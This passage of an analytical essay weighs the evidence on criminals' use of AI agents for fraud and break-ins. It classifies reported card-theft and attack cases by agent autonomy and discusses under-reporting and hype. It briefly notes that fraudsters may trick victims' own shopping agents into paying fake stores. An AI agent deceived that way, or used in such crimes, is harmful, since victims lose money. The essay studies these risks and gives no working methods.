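| Theft of 600,000 card records | Agents directed by a person | One operator gave 1,951 instructions |
| Attack reported by Sysdig, July 2026 | An agent alone, for the attack only | Cisco's claim covers the execution, not a complete fraud |
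| "Single-prompt" theft of 185,000 cards | Possibly an agent alone, for the theft only | The claim stops at the stolen card details |
| African survey and Indian payments | Unclear | "In some capacity" and "AI-assisted" fit every kind of use |

None of these is a fraud that an agent ran end to end. Such a fraud could still have taken place without being reported, because a criminal who managed it would have no reason to announce it.

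The cases in which agents did the most were computer break-ins. Agents may be better at breaking into computers than at deceiving people, because they find out at once whether a stolen password works, while a victim who stops replying might be suspicious, busy or asleep. But an agent's role in a break-in may also be easier to detect, because investigators can recover records from the hacked network or the attacker's server. The victim of a romance scam in a private chat has only the messages, which look the same whoever wrote them. Agents might be just as common in romance scams but much harder to find.

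The classification also leaves out fraud that can occur through agents criminals don't own, which a count of criminals' agents would miss. In RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, Arzu Abbasova argues that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI that people ask for help, not the people themselves. For example, a victim's own shopping agent might pay a fake store. Hughes and colleagues had a similar worry about companies that adopt poorly secured agents.

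### Why agents could be more common than the evidence suggests

Nobody has good figures on how many criminals use AI, let alone agents. Lucente (2026), in the United Nations crime research institute's *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, found no systematic, comparable evidence of how quickly or widely criminals were adopting AI, or how much they gained from it. Police and victim records are not set up to capture AI use, so striking individual cases have largely shaped policy. Lucente's own account of agents that can automate whole campaigns relies on Interpol's March assessment, which relied on one of those cases.

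Abbasova cites a 370% increase in 2025–26 in reports to Britain's national fraud reporting service that identified AI as an enabler. The figure does not distinguish AI agents from other uses of AI, such as voice cloning. Some of the rise could come from victims and call handlers who had learned to look for AI. The percentage also does not show how many reports there were, since a rise from 100 to 470 and a rise from 10,000 to 47,000 are both increases of 370%.

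Under-reporting adds to this, because victims are probably least likely to report the small thefts that agents would make cheaper to commit. Investigators also need the instructions an agent received to learn whether a person was directing it, and AI developers have those only for their own services. The exact count of 1,951 instructions suggests that somebody obtained the card thief's records. A more careful thief might have deleted them, so the known cases may overrepresent careless criminals.

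Other errors make agents seem more common than they are. A security company gets more attention for reporting an "autonomous" attack than for reporting one in which a person directed the AI throughout, and officials who expect to find AI may see it where there is none. Hidden use makes it hard to know how common agents are, but it isn't evidence that they are common.

Police could learn more about scammers' use of AI agents from the devices they already seize. African forces took 2,341 in Operation Red Card 2.0 alone. If investigators examined a random sample from several raids, they could estimate how many conversations workers typed, how many they pasted from a chatbot and how many ran automatically. The sample would still be biased, because a compound full of workers is much easier to find and raid than a few rented servers.
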